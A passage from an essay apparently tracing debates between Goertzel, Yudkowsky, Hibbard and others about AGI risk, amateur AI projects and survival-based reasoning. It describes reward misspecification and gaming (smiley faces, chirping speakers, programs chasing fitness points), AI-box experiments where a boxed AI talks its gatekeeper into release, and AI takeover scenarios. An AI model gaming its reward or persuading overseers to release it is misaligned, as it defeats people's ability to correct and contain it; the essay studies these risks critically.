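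If he remembered this correctly, she replaced a strong claim that she could not support with a weak one that hardly anyone disputed. The weak claim still matters to a builder. Goertzel promised to stop if somebody gave him a rational argument that his work would "most probably" be destructive. That appears to mean a chance of more than one half, yet few engineers would open a bridge with a one-in-ten chance of collapse. The lack of such an argument was a good reason not to call him a future mass murderer, but a much weaker reason to think that OpenCog would be safe.

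A commenter under the dialogue argued that a hard takeoff would give the AI enormous power, and that its goals would become permanent as it learned to understand and rewrite itself. He thought the result would be horrible unless those goals included everything people value, and that no AI would arrive at human values by itself. His reasoning is at least easy to check, but it assumes a hard takeoff, which Goertzel thought he had no way to estimate.

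Muehlhauser and Goertzel also disagreed about an AI whose goal was to rearrange every molecule into the shape of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser doubted that it would give up this goal, since changing its mind would not produce more Mickey Mouses. Goertzel thought that a real mind would not have the resources to work everything out from explicit goals, and that its other mental processes would gradually pull it away from such a stupid one. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this. The same drift might also pull a mind away from good goals, so he would need a reason to think that compassion was more stable than the Mickey Mouse goal.

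### Training a machine to value happiness

Goertzel's answer to the random-mind argument relies on teaching an AGI what people care about. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had already proposed a way to do this in 2001. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. The AGI would have a built-in ability to recognize happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and its reward would be human happiness.

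Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of failure in the draft of his chapter on global risks, arguing that a superintelligence with this reward might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to SL4, answered that the story was inconsistent because it required an AI brilliant enough to take over the world yet too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human being.

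In a reply that Hibbard quoted at length, Yudkowsky argued that it is easy to tell two things apart but hard to decide which of them to count as good. He imagined training an AI on three human smiles, labeled good, and twelve pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labeled not good. Years later, the AI encounters eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three smiley faces. It can distinguish the human smiles from the smiley faces, but "human smiles" and "anything shaped like a smile" both fit all fifteen training examples, so the examples don't determine whether two or five of the new things are good.

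The trainer could add smiley faces to the list of bad examples, which would fix this mistake but not similar ones he hadn't thought of. Yudkowsky's tank detector had failed in the same way, and he argued that a network the size of a planet would also have failed if trained on the same photographs.

Hibbard replied that people constantly agree about what words mean, and that they have a very clear consensus that a molecular smiley face is not a human. He argued that an AI would learn that consensus if it were rewarded for agreeing with people. By 2004 he had changed his design accordingly, so that the AI would keep learning from people what happiness is, and had repudiated the built-in recognition of his 2001 version. He wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the earlier paper, but thought there was no chance of that.

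Yudkowsky thought Hibbard's appeal to consensus only moved the problem to how the AI would recognize agreement. An AI that wants people's agreement might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement. Hibbard was probably right that a very capable AI would know what people mean by agreement, but he didn't show that the reward would lead it to care about the same thing. Unlike a fixed list of examples, his method does let people mark the first chirping speaker as a mistake, as long as they can still correct the AI.

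Hibbard had also thought about how a happiness score could go wrong. Suppose nine people have a happiness of 5 and one has −5, so that the average is 4. An AI could raise the average to 5 by killing the unhappy person. Hibbard wanted the AI to keep counting the dead at the lowest possible score. If that is −10, killing this person lowers the average to 3.5, so the AI does better by cheering them up. He also wanted it to give unhappiness extra weight, so that it would concentrate on the people who most needed help.

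Yudkowsky dismissed such refinements as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. That was too harsh, because the rule about the dead removes a real incentive to kill. But the rule fixes a failure that Hibbard had foreseen, and Yudkowsky was worried about unforeseen ones. Hibbard did not promise to find them all. He thought nobody could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, so he wrote that "more likely" was "about as good as it gets".

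*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a later LessWrong essay, extends Hibbard's complaint about inconsistency. It calls the AIs in such doomsday stories logically incoherent and predicts that a real one would notice the fault in its design and probably make itself safer. People would see the conflict between the smiley faces and what the programmer meant as a fault, but the AI would have a reason to fix it only if it already cared what the programmer meant.

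A commenter under *The genie knows but doesn't care*, another LessWrong post, described a position between the two camps. In this view, builders might be able to make an AI that cared roughly about its users' intentions and did not improve itself too fast, then use it to work out how to control later AIs. This is close to what Goertzel wanted, and it explicitly requires that the AI's initial goals be close enough to good ones for it to help correct them, and that people have time to make the corrections.

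### Whether careful work would finish in time

In the 2008 comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Shane Legg made a more practical objection to putting theory first. He argued that safety work without a concrete design would miss things and finish too late. When Yudkowsky replied, Legg added that the institute was one small group among many worldwide, working on a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. He concluded that it was unlikely to finish first and that its work was unlikely to affect the future of humanity.

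Another commenter wrote, "Then we're all doomed." Nesov had already objected that speed is useless unless the result is good, and Yudkowsky replied that safety and design were not separate jobs. He described Friendly AI as AGI research that excluded unstable designs. He had noticed that builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had worked out, which looked to him like "automatic killers".

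Carl Shulman, another commenter, accepted that a project could sometimes have a reason to cut its precautions in order to beat a worse one, but warned that builders would judge this in their own favour. An invented example shows how much depends on that judgement. A careful project has a 10 per cent chance of finishing first and a 90 per cent chance of a good result if it does. Its careless rivals have a 20 per cent chance of a good result. The overall chance is 27 per cent. If the project cuts some precautions, its chance of finishing first rises to 40 per cent:

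| Chance of a good result if the hurried project wins | Overall chance of a good result |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 36 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 24 per cent |

To tell whether hurrying will help or do harm, a builder has to know how much safety he is giving up, and Yudkowsky thought a builder could not know this.

A later commenter suggested that the careful group could give its finished theory of friendliness to whoever was ahead, to be combined with their nearly finished AGI. If that worked, Legg's worry about finishing late would matter less. But his point about missing things applies here too, since a theory developed without a particular design in mind may not fit the design that is finished first.

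The institute kept to its strategy for some years. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said that civilization did not seem to be handling the problem by itself, so his group meant to "just go do it", starting by mapping the theoretical problems. The charity researcher Holden Karnofsky told him that he often discussed with Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt how bad the institute's strategy was, and that he didn't really know what the institute was doing or why.

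### The argument after language models

By 2025 large companies had trained language models on much of the internet, and both sides could cite new systems. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the danger that year in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Goertzel replied in *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong* that they had again slid from saying AGI might kill everyone to saying it would.

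He thought language models were evidence against the idea that intelligence and values can vary independently. Training changes how these models behave, which he took as a hint that machines can learn values. He also thought that more intelligent animals tend to be more compassionate, and compared mammals with reptiles as an example. But mammals also nurse and protect their young, which could explain their warmth regardless of their intelligence. A reader of his 2010 essay had made a similar point, that a social animal may need empathy but an engineered mind has no obvious need for it.

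A commenter under the 2025 essay pointed out that Goertzel had overstated the book's claim, which is about what will happen if someone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques. The commenter, who largely agreed with the book, said the trouble is that people grow neural networks by training rather than crafting them. Companies can change what a model does, but in the commenter's view not precisely enough for a machine more capable than they are.

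Goertzel did not expect these techniques to produce AGI by themselves either. In his debate with Shapira, he said that language models are poor at long-term memory, creativity, and tying their reasoning to observed reality. Companies freeze a model after training, whereas a brain keeps learning. He wanted to use the models as a source of knowledge inside a different kind of system, Hyperon, which his team was building. He expects the first AGI to work differently from a chatbot, which limits what he can conclude from a chatbot's good behavior. The same difference limits what Yudkowsky and Soares can conclude about Hyperon.

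Shapira helped to narrow the disagreement by separating three claims:

- At least one possible AI combines extreme intelligence with terrible values. Goertzel thought this was probably true.
- Such AIs make up a large share of the possible ones. He was less sure.
- People will build one. Both men agreed that this was what mattered.

Goertzel compared making a good AGI to raising a child, which he thought was "not that hard", citing his three kind adult children as evidence. Shapira replied that it is difficult to tell how much of their compassion was built in. Goertzel agreed that the capacity for compassion was built in, and said that builders would have to give an AGI the right motivations and structure before an upbringing could work. Builders would therefore still face the problem that Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued about.

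Goertzel also had a working example of learning by building. OmegaClaw, a program from his team, joins a language model to a symbolic memory and can rewrite some of its own code during a conversation. At first it made these changes directly to itself and occasionally broke. At other times it misunderstood what its user wanted and did "the wrong dumb thing". The team now has it copy itself and try each change on the copy.

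The team adopted this sensible precaution after running the program. It works best against obvious failures, such as a change that stops the copy from running. A change that shifts the copy slightly toward the wrong goal might pass the test.

He had also tried theory. In 2025 he worked on the mathematics of self-modification and convinced himself that a compassionate AI above a certain level of intelligence would very probably stay compassionate, because it would have the resources to simulate the effects of a change to itself before making it. He could not show this for an AI of roughly human ability, which would understand itself less well. He also could not convince himself that an AI with nasty goals would become kind as it grew.

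These results leave Goertzel closer to Yudkowsky than his tone suggests. An AI's goals have to be good before it becomes superhuman, and neither man has a proof that they will stay good as its abilities grow. They disagree about whether trial and error can get an AI through that transition safely. Goertzel now expects a massive increase in ability within six to twelve months of the first human-level AGI, and considers the period before superintelligence the most dangerous. He fears that rival governments will race each other through it. Yet his 2010 plan ended with humanity studying the early systems and then deciding together whether to continue. He told Shapira that the world did not seem to be moving toward that kind of cooperation.

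Goertzel's preferred remedy is to spread AGI development among many people, so that no company or government controls it. That would help if the resulting systems kept one another in check, but it would make things worse if any one of them could do irreversible damage. If 100 independent projects each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 63 per cent. When Shapira asked Goertzel whether he would double the speed of all AI research if he could, Goertzel said yes, because he expected his own group to build AGI first anyway. Doubling the speed would keep the order of arrival the same, but it would halve the time everyone had to learn from the early systems.

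Goertzel planned to give OmegaClaw a goal system with compassion near the top and to begin experimenting with it in the autumn of 2026. The results could support either side. Goertzel's view would gain support if OmegaClaw kept the same goals through many rewrites, even when it could gain by dropping them, and if his team could use the failures they found in small versions to predict those of larger ones. Yudkowsky's view would gain support if a version that had behaved well pursued different goals after an upgrade, or if repairs that worked on a weak version failed on a stronger one. Good behaviour below human level would be limited evidence about a superhuman AI, but if the team repeatedly failed to predict how the next version would behave, that would be a strong reason not to build it.

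## The view that amateur projects are too weak to be dangerous

Yudkowsky and Goertzel argued about what would happen if a builder succeeded. Many readers of the same forums thought amateurs had no chance of succeeding, so the argument hardly applied to them. Yudkowsky largely agreed with these readers about the present. In the comments on Stuart_Armstrong's LessWrong thread *Advice for AI makers* (2010), he called Friendly AI a problem that would occupy several geniuses for a decade or two. He wrote that AGI was easier, but still hard enough to explain why "the hordes of would-be meddling dabblers haven't killed us all already".

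Yudkowsky was explaining why people had survived so far, and did not claim that they would stay safe. According to his "Moore's law of mad science", the difficulty of building AGI, which had protected everyone, was shrinking. To dismiss amateurs permanently, a sceptic has to argue that this difficulty is very great or that it is falling very slowly.

### What the professionals had managed

The 2009 commenter who brought up the simulated monkey in its five-by-five playroom took the example from a 2005 paper by leading researchers. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, he pointed out that one of them was Andrew Barto, who "basically invented" reinforcement learning. If experts of that standard had got no further, a hobbyist had presumably achieved even less.

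He also thought that AI was not making even incremental progress, and that Yudkowsky's warning about ever more impressive programs therefore gave people no reason to worry yet. The warning covered only programs that outdid all earlier ones. It does not apply to most amateurs, who repeat old work or fall short of it, but it does apply to the rare amateur who gets ahead of everyone else.

Other readers were just as unimpressed by the professionals. Richard Kennaway, who found Lenat's papers and put them online, was "deeply sceptical" of all AI work to date. He considered Friendly AI a real but remote problem, and encouraged anyone who thought they could rebuild EURISKO to try. Another reader asked how worried to be about DARPA, the American military research agency, which was funding attempts at human-level AI. He thought perhaps not very, because at least two of its projects had already failed.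 A reader who followed such programmes agreed that large, bureaucratic ones were not very worrying. He was more concerned that a funded researcher might drift from the stated goal and work on general AI in the hope of a bigger grant.

Even people who worried about AI had little fear of hobbyists in particular. One commenter, who thought no software container could reliably hold a self-improving AI, saw no significant chance that anybody would recreate EURISKO in their spare time and have it take off soon. He still spent some time worrying about it because he was unsure of his estimate.

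The playroom was better evidence about amateurs than about AI as a whole. Researchers often choose a tiny world because it isolates the question they want to study, so its size is weak evidence of the field's limits. The commenter had said only that the playroom's inhabitant would not take over the world "anytime soon", which was right. But the playroom was a very poor guide to what professionals would build in the following decades. Twenty years after the paper, large companies were selling language models that could converse on most subjects and write programs, though amateurs remained behind the professionals.

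### Adding up small chances

Even if each builder is right that his own program is almost certainly harmless, the builders may be dangerous as a group. Suppose 1,000 projects each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1000, or about 0.1 per cent. With about 7 billion people alive in 2010, the expected number of deaths is about 7 million.

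A thousand is not an absurd number of projects. Murray had counted 354 open-source AI projects on one website in 2001, although many of them were not attempts to build a mind. But nobody had measured the one-in-a-million figure or had any obvious way to. If the true figure were one in a billion, the total for a thousand projects would be one in a million, and most people would reasonably ignore it.

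The assumption of independence also matters. All amateurs might fail for the same reason, such as lacking an insight that nobody outside a large laboratory could reach. Suppose there is a one-in-10,000 chance that amateurs could reach the insight after all, and that each project would then have a 1 per cent chance of finding it and causing a disaster. Each project still has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. But the chance that at least one of 1,000 projects does so is now only about 0.01 per cent, because in nearly every case none of them can succeed.

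The risk is also unlikely to be spread evenly. If 990 of the projects are harmless and the other ten each have a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, the total is again about 0.1 per cent. An advocate of caution would then do best to find those ten and leave the rest alone. Although the combined risk is a reason to pay attention to amateurs as a group, it is a poor reason to tell any particular hobbyist that he is endangering the world.

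Some readers will object that multiplying a made-up probability by seven billion lives can make any activity look intolerable. LessWrong readers called an extreme version of this problem "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary unarmed mugger who threatens a harm so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over the money. A total of 0.1 per cent is not tiny in that sense, and people buy insurance against less likely events. In *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, one commenter suggested that a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction was enough to justify asking whether anyone was looking into it. The first calculation gives ten times that figure, and the one with a shared obstacle only just reaches it. The mugging objection does apply to the number that went into the sum, which was small, invented and hard to check.

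### Whether survival is evidence of safety

Hobbyists had been trying since the 1980s and everybody was still alive, but that doesn't show that their projects were too weak to be dangerous. A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to keep a record, so people will always look back on a history without one, whether their ancestors were safe or lucky. A commenter in the 2009 thread offered this as a silly explanation for why AI had stagnated, writing that in worlds where it hadn't, "you're dead and hence not reading this."

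Russian roulette, an example from the 2010 thread, helps quantify the problem. Suppose a player picks up a six-chamber revolver that is equally likely to be empty or to hold one cartridge. He spins the cylinder before every pull, so if the gun is loaded, each pull has a one-in-six chance of killing him. He pulls the trigger ten times, and the gun never fires.

An empty gun was certain to click all ten times, while a loaded one had a (5/6)^10, or about 16 per cent, chance of doing so. Starting from even odds, the probability that the gun is loaded is therefore 0.16 divided by 1.16, or about 14 per cent. The player might object that he could never have heard anything except clicks, and conclude that the clicks are not evidence. He would then still put the probability at 50 per cent, and be much more afraid of the eleventh pull.

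| How the player treats his survival | Chance that the gun is loaded | Chance that the next pull kills him |
|---|---|---|
| As ordinary evidence | 14 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| As no evidence | 50 per cent | 8.3 per cent |

Counting the survivors supports the ordinary treatment. Suppose 600 players have empty guns and 600 have loaded ones, and each pulls the trigger ten times. All 600 with empty guns survive, along with about 97 of the others, so 14 per cent of the 697 survivors are holding a loaded gun. If they all bet at even odds that their guns were loaded, they would lose a lot of money. A spectator behind bulletproof glass, who would have seen any death, also arrives at 14 per cent, and it would be odd for a surviving player who knows the same facts to disagree.

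The case for ignoring survival starts from how people collect evidence. A fisherman whose net has a wide mesh learns nothing about small fish from failing to catch any, because they would slip through the net in any lake. Similarly, the player can't hear a fatal shot. With either gun, if he hears anything, he will hear a click, so hearing one can't help him tell which gun he has.

But the comparison with the net ignores that the player might have died, which was much more likely with a loaded gun. The fisherman will be there to look at his catch whichever lake he is on. The player's best reply is to suppose that there are many copies of him, as some interpretations of quantum mechanics imply. Some copies would then survive ten pulls even if every copy had a loaded gun, so it would be no surprise that someone survived. Philosophers still disagree about whether he should also consider how few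 would survive. For someone who does not already believe in the copies, counting survivors seems the better guide.

Several people in the 2009 thread objected to what this reasoning implies. One asked why anyone should worry about any risk if nobody needs to think about worlds in which they are dead. Another commenter applied the reasoning to AI and contrasted it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's rule of maximizing the probability of an acceptable outcome. Suppose rushing to build AGI has a 49 per cent chance of leading to utopia, a 50 per cent chance of extinction, and a 1 per cent chance of long-term misery. Waiting has a 70 per cent chance of utopia, 10 per cent of extinction, and 20 per cent of misery. Bostrom's rule favours waiting. But someone who ignores the futures with no survivors would compare a 98 per cent chance of utopia with 78 per cent, and would rush. The commenter warned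 that a person had better be "damn sure" of the reasoning before acting on it.

His objection is decisive against ignoring future deaths, but it is weaker against someone who only refuses to take comfort from past survival. The player whose estimate stays at 50 per cent still wants to live, and he has more reason than the other player to put the gun down.

The dispute over whether survival counts as evidence matters less for amateur projects than it first appears to. Even if survival does count, the record of failed projects can rule out the claim that a typical hobby project is very dangerous but cannot test the figure in the adding-up argument. If we start from even odds between no danger and a fixed chance of disaster from each project, a thousand harmless failures reduce the probability of a 1 in 100 danger from 50 per cent to about 0.004 per cent. They leave the probability of a one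 in a million danger at almost exactly 50 per cent, because people would very probably have survived either way.

It is also unclear which failures count as evidence for this view. One reader of the 2009 thread asked how long computers had been powerful enough for AGI, if only the right idea was missing. Projects from before computers were powerful enough would have failed even with the right idea, so their failures are not evidence about later projects.

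Close calls are better evidence because people survive to report them. Suppose a loaded gun also has a one-in-six chance, at each pull, of misfiring and burning the player's hand without killing him. A player who survives ten pulls has about an 11 per cent chance of avoiding a burn. If his hand is unharmed, he should lower his estimate of the chance that the gun is loaded from 50 per cent to about 10, even if he doesn't treat his survival as evidence.

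An early warning from an amateur project might be a program that improved itself for a week and then stalled, or one that spread to other computers and did some damage before people stopped it. Mind.Forth did nothing like this in all the years Murray worked on it. That is a good reason to think such programs were far from dangerous, however much weight one gives to humanity's survival as evidence. It is less reassuring to anyone who expects a hard takeoff, because a program that goes from harmless to uncontrollable in a few days might give no earlier sign.

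### The worry that caution is the greater danger

Rwallace, who had called strong recursive self-improvement a figment of the imagination, thought the fear of amateur projects was more dangerous than the projects. He set out his reasons most fully in *Why safety is not safe* (rwallace, 2009). The essay opens with a story set in 3009, in which a librarian travels by horse and cart. He has read in an old book about people who flew to the Moon and hoped to reach the stars. No war or plague ended their age, and he dies forty years later without learning what did. Much later, the Sun grows hotter and humanity dies out.

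The essay then turns to China, whose fleets under Admiral Zheng He sailed as far as East Africa in the fifteenth century, in ships arguably better than any in Europe. The fleets were gone by the sixteenth century. The immediate cause was political, and historians still disagree about the deeper ones. Rwallace concluded that some unnoticed force had done more harm to China's future than war, plague and famine together. Other civilizations had always been able to carry on when one faltered, but he feared that globalization would soon leave no others.

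He wanted technology to advance as fast as possible so that people could settle in space while they still had the chance. He thought that chance might be gone by 2100, partly because people had already used up the most accessible fossil fuels. He also blamed the lack of better technology for more than fifty million deaths a year, close to the figure Yudkowsky had used in 1999. He argued that people overlook such losses because evolution made them alert to violence but barely able to notice slow decline.

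His point about bias is fair, and it applies to anyone who counts the risks of building something but not the risks of going without it. His example from China is weaker, because if nobody understands what ended the voyages, their end is poor evidence that a warning about AI would have a similar effect. Europe also kept exploring, just as other researchers would have kept working on AI if every reader of LessWrong had stopped.

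The replies in the two threads pressed him on several points:

- One commenter distinguished fast dangers from slow ones. He thought careless AI research could wipe out civilization within 30, 50 or 100 years, while rwallace had cited geological evidence, and it seemed unwise to increase a fast danger in order to reduce a slow one. Rwallace conceded that humanity would almost certainly still exist in a century. He answered that its chance of leaving the planet might not.
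- The same commenter doubted that progress always requires software for managing complexity. Once Newton had a correct theory of motion, people could throw away nearly all the earlier books on the subject. Rwallace allowed that this could happen again but expected the important problems of the coming century to be complicated ones.
- Another question was whether better technology would protect people from weapons or only give them worse ones. Rwallace replied that engineered plagues were already possible and effective defences were not, so people needed more intelligence quickly. This assumes that the defences would arrive before the next generation of weapons.

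Readers of the essay spent the most time on whether a collapse would be permanent, as rwallace needed to show it would be. A civilization that recovers after 500 years of terrible suffering can still reach the stars, unlike one that goes extinct. One pessimistic commenter said that miners had used up the minerals near the surface, so survivors without modern machinery could not reach the rest. Others answered that ruined cities would be full of already refined metal, and that even a poor farming society could spare 2 or 5 per cent of its people for science. A graduate student in sociology estimated a less than 1 per cent chance that scarce resources would halve average incomes in many rich countries within fifty years. These were amateur estimates too, but none of the pessimists offered a better-supported one.

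The commenter asciilifeform took the fear of decline much further than rwallace did. He accepted that an AGI might kill everybody and called this an honourable death, preferable to old age or a war over dwindling resources. Someone compared him to an acquaintance who drove recklessly and said life was all about taking risks. Estimates of the danger can't deter a builder who thinks this way, and he would be risking the lives of people who have not agreed to it.

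One reader thought the two camps wanted much the same future but disagreed about the facts. In this reader's view, a hard takeoff would mean the first AGI had to be exactly right, however long that took, but speed mattered more if there would be no hard takeoff and people had to reach the stars through ordinary engineering. Another reader suggested preparing for both possibilities, since nobody had the data to justify focusing on one.

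Rwallace's argument is weakest for hobbyists. He thought that nobody could build a human-level AGI in the near future, but that a young programmer might learn something crucial to civilization by rebuilding EURISKO. Both can be true, because a program can be very useful without being dangerous. But a spare-time project that is too small to destroy the world is also unlikely to save it, so the expected loss from abandoning it is small. Another commenter's estimate for rwallace's argument, 1 in 50,000, is also below the 1-in-10,000 threshold for asking whether anybody was looking into a risk. The claim that commenter doubted most was that warnings about AI would hold back progress, and the growth of the large AI companies since then suggests he was right to doubt it.

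## How safety advocates dealt with particular builders

In the known cases, most builders who were warned about AI carried on, which suggests that Rwallace had little reason to fear such warnings would make promising builders give up. Yudkowsky took part in nearly all of these cases, and much of what we know about them comes from him or from people he had argued with.

### The visit to Webmind

Yudkowsky visited Webmind in 2000 to ask Goertzel's team to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. He was also planning an AGI of his own, and Goertzel recalled 25 years later that Yudkowsky used the same visit to show off Flare, the programming language he was designing for it. Goertzel sees this as part of a decades-long contradiction, in which Yudkowsky has alternated between saying that only he can build a safe AGI and saying that anyone who builds one will kill everybody.

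The two halves of the visit are easier to reconcile than Goertzel suggests. Someone who thinks his own design is safe and another team's is dangerous can ask that team to stop without contradicting himself. But he will have trouble persuading them, because he would benefit if they stopped, so Goertzel had no obvious way to tell a safety warning from a competitor's pitch.

He may also remember the request as firmer than it was. Yudkowsky had only recently argued that each year of delay meant about 55 million deaths, and until April 2001 he kept revising his plan for reaching a seed AI quickly. Asking builders to think about safety fits what he wrote in those years much better than asking them to stop.

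Webmind carried on until it closed in April 2001, and Goertzel went on to another project, Novamente. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute formally began developing the Flare language in July 2001, under Dmitriy Myshkin, and cancelled it in 2003. The timeline attributes the cancellation to technical trouble and changing priorities, not safety, although Yudkowsky had decided in late 2002 that he was not ready to write code.

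### The builder who trusted a fitness metric

Yudkowsky had more success with a builder he does not name. The man admired evolutionary algorithms, which produce programs by random variation and selection. He apparently believed that an AI would turn out well if he could find the right fitness metric, the score that determines which programs the algorithm copies.

An algorithm that copies the highest-scoring programs can select only for what affects the score. Suppose the builder tests each program in 1,000 imaginary situations and gives it a point whenever it helps the people in them. A program whose goal is to help people would score 1,000, but so would one whose only goal is to get points and that has worked out how to get them. The algorithm would copy both, and the builder may not find out which kind he has until the program can get points some other way.

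In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky wrote about the builder who lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky said he "sort-of-succeeded" in convincing the man that he had to take Friendly AI into account and that no metric would do the job for him. He told the story as a lesson about pride and did not say whether the man then dropped the project or looked for a safer design.

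This builder was the only one in these cases who conceded, when warned, that his own project was dangerous. His remorse assumed that the project could have worked, but nothing in the story suggests that it was close. If persuading him did any good, it was probably by influencing what he chose to build later.

Yudkowsky also tried demonstrations. In March 2002 he played an AI locked inside a computer, while a volunteer, Nathan Russell, played the gatekeeper who decided whether to let it out. Yudkowsky persuaded Russell to let it out, and did the same with David McFadzean that July. These results give builders a reason not to rely on a human gatekeeper alone to contain an unfinished program until they trust it, but they are not evidence that any program of 2002 could have persuaded its gatekeeper.

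### Choosing the institute's own programmers

The Singularity Institute was itself looking for builders. In April 2003 Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that the institute needed bright programmers and an executive director, and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talent. A page called "So You Want To Be a Seed AI Programmer" set out what the institute expected of applicants.

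The page apparently made the bar look very high. Years later, a LessWrong reader jokingly recalled it as saying that anyone with an IQ below 9000 should do nothing except give the institute money. He then admitted that he had made up the figure and that the page might not mention IQ at all. Another person suspected that the page was partly out of date by then. The joke suggests how the criteria struck a potential applicant, but it is poor evidence of what they actually were.

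Yudkowsky delivered the same message in person. He recalled having trouble explaining to a pleasant man who was eager to start work on Friendly AI that the man "didn't have a hope".

Strict entry criteria make sense for a project in which one programmer's mistake could be fatal, but they have two faults as a way of making other projects safer. The institute could not stop a rejected applicant from starting his own project, and he had just read that nothing in the world mattered more than this work. The criteria also relied partly on people judging themselves, which would probably rule out careful programmers who doubted their ability but not overconfident ones.

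### "We all die" and "mostly harmless"

In January 2005 Yudkowsky gave his bluntest warning about a particular project, saying that if Goertzel's Novamente succeeded, "we all die". In September 2007 Yudkowsky's institute made Goertzel its Director of Research.

Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, a biography from that period, describes him as responsible for the direction of the institute's research division and as acting chief executive of Novamente. The following July, the institute helped him found OpenCog, which used Novamente's code. Google's Summer of Code, which pays students to work on open-source software, funded 11 interns for OpenCog that summer.

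The programmer Wei Dai publicly challenged the institute to explain why it was working with Goertzel if his success would kill everyone. He received the answer "mostly harmless".

The two statements do not strictly contradict each other. The first is about what would happen if Novamente worked, and the second depends on how likely it was to work. If the project had only a 1-in-100,000 chance of success, someone might call it mostly harmless even if success was certain to kill everyone. But with nearly 7 billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be close to 70,000, which is a strange risk for a safety organization to help fund.

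When a critic on LessWrong later called Goertzel a former researcher at the institute, somebody writing on its behalf objected that Goertzel had never drawn a salary and had long opposed its ideas. People close to the institute said that Tyler Emerson, its executive director from 2004 to 2009, had merely thought it would be good to fund one of Goertzel's projects.

Another reader asked why the institute had then given Goertzel the title Director of Research, and quoted an earlier complaint by someone inside it. The insider said that the institute had backed OpenCog because people said they would not support an organization that developed no code, and had installed Goertzel because they said Yudkowsky lacked academic credentials, but that neither step had changed anything. The institute's defender replied that he was willing to call the appointment a mistake on Emerson's part.

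If this account is right, the institute gave in to the pressure to have code, which Yudkowsky had blamed for his own error. It sponsored somebody else's code partly to win the respect of the same kind of audience.

Goertzel remembers the appointment as a chance for the two men to debate at length and see how well they could reconcile their views, which "turned out to be not all that well". He says they parted as friends who still disagreed on many fundamentals. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, OpenCog remained central to his work there until 2010, the year he published his attack on the "Scary Idea". Hiring him had not changed his mind, and it had given his project money and a respectable sponsor.

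### Lunch with a creationist

By his own account, Yudkowsky tried to argue with individual builders until he met one who did not believe in evolution. They sat at the same table at one of the first AGI conferences, probably in 2006 or later, because Goertzel has organized the field's annual conference since 2006.

One builder was a professional who led a funded AGI project inside a major corporation, with a staff and plenty of computing power. Yudkowsky thought the man had better academic credentials than he did and probably at least three times his salary. Like nearly everyone else in the field, the man was writing code without waiting for a theory of how to keep a program's goals stable. Journalists used to ask Yudkowsky whether the law should stop people like this man.

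Over lunch, Yudkowsky mentioned evolutionary psychology, the study of how natural selection shaped the mind. The man replied that he didn't accept evolution because it contradicted the Bible. Yudkowsky wrote in September 2008 that this was when he really understood that nobody had to pass a test before starting an AGI project.

He had thought builders fell somewhat short of what an AGI researcher should be. He now saw them as ordinary scientists and programmers who thought it would be exciting to build a mind and did not know why it was hard. He believed that first-rate researchers such as Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, knew what they could not do and worked on something else, which left AGI to people who misjudged the difficulty.

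Yudkowsky's readers were less sure than he was that a creationist could not contribute. He asked them whether somebody could know enough to build a mind reliably, rather than by luck, and still be a creationist. At least one reader strongly agreed that somebody could. Another mentioned Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for a method of copying DNA and also held crank views about AIDS. A third pointed out that Yudkowsky gave little weight to celebrated AI researchers who thought human-level AI was a long way off, yet trusted his own judgement of a stranger after a few minutes' conversation. Michael Vassar, by contrast, wrote that he would be astounded to find a creationist at his own level. A commenter called Ben G asked what Vassar meant by "level", and jokingly suggested it might mean agreeing with Vassar's beliefs.

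The man's case is good evidence that the field did not screen who entered it. It does little to show that builders can't be persuaded, because Yudkowsky doesn't say he tried to persuade the man of anything, and the builder with the fitness metric had changed his mind.

Yudkowsky's second reason for losing interest in individuals was that ordinary AGI researchers were, he wrote, "not even dangerous, as individuals". He worried about the community as a whole, because its members could learn from each other's partial successes and accumulate tricks that worked, as natural selection had done.

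Suppose it takes 100 tricks to build an AGI, and each of 50 hobbyists has found two that none of the others have. None of them is close to succeeding, but if they all publish, any reader has the full set. Persuading one hobbyist to quit before he publishes withholds only two tricks, and somebody else may find those next year. An advocate who believes this should worry more about what hobbyists share than about who is building.

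One reader instead thought that society would be safer the more people took part in the invention. That may well be true while the programs are weak and people have time to react, but broad participation is a poor safeguard if finding the last missing technique leads straight to a hard takeoff, in which a program's abilities grow too fast for people to respond.

By Yudkowsky's reasoning, OpenCog was a bad project for the institute to support. It was open source, so volunteers and interns could add whatever worked to code that anybody could copy. "Mostly harmless" might fairly describe Novamente working alone, but it does not cover the danger Yudkowsky said he was worried about.

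### Asking people to leave EURISKO alone

The 2009 proposal to rebuild EURISKO called for an open-source version "available for all to play". Yudkowsky replied in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* that he was glad Douglas Lenat had never published the code, and that rebuilding EURISKO would not be "a service to the human species". He did not think Lenat had withheld the code for safety reasons.

A commenter mocked this as "security by obscurity", a programmers' term for relying on secrecy instead of sound design. Somebody asked him what a real solution would look like. When readers revived the thread much later, one of them tried to answer, arguing that secrecy makes a rogue more likely to outsmart mainstream researchers, and that if well-intentioned people knew as much as the reckless ones, they could respond to a dangerous AGI with one of their own.

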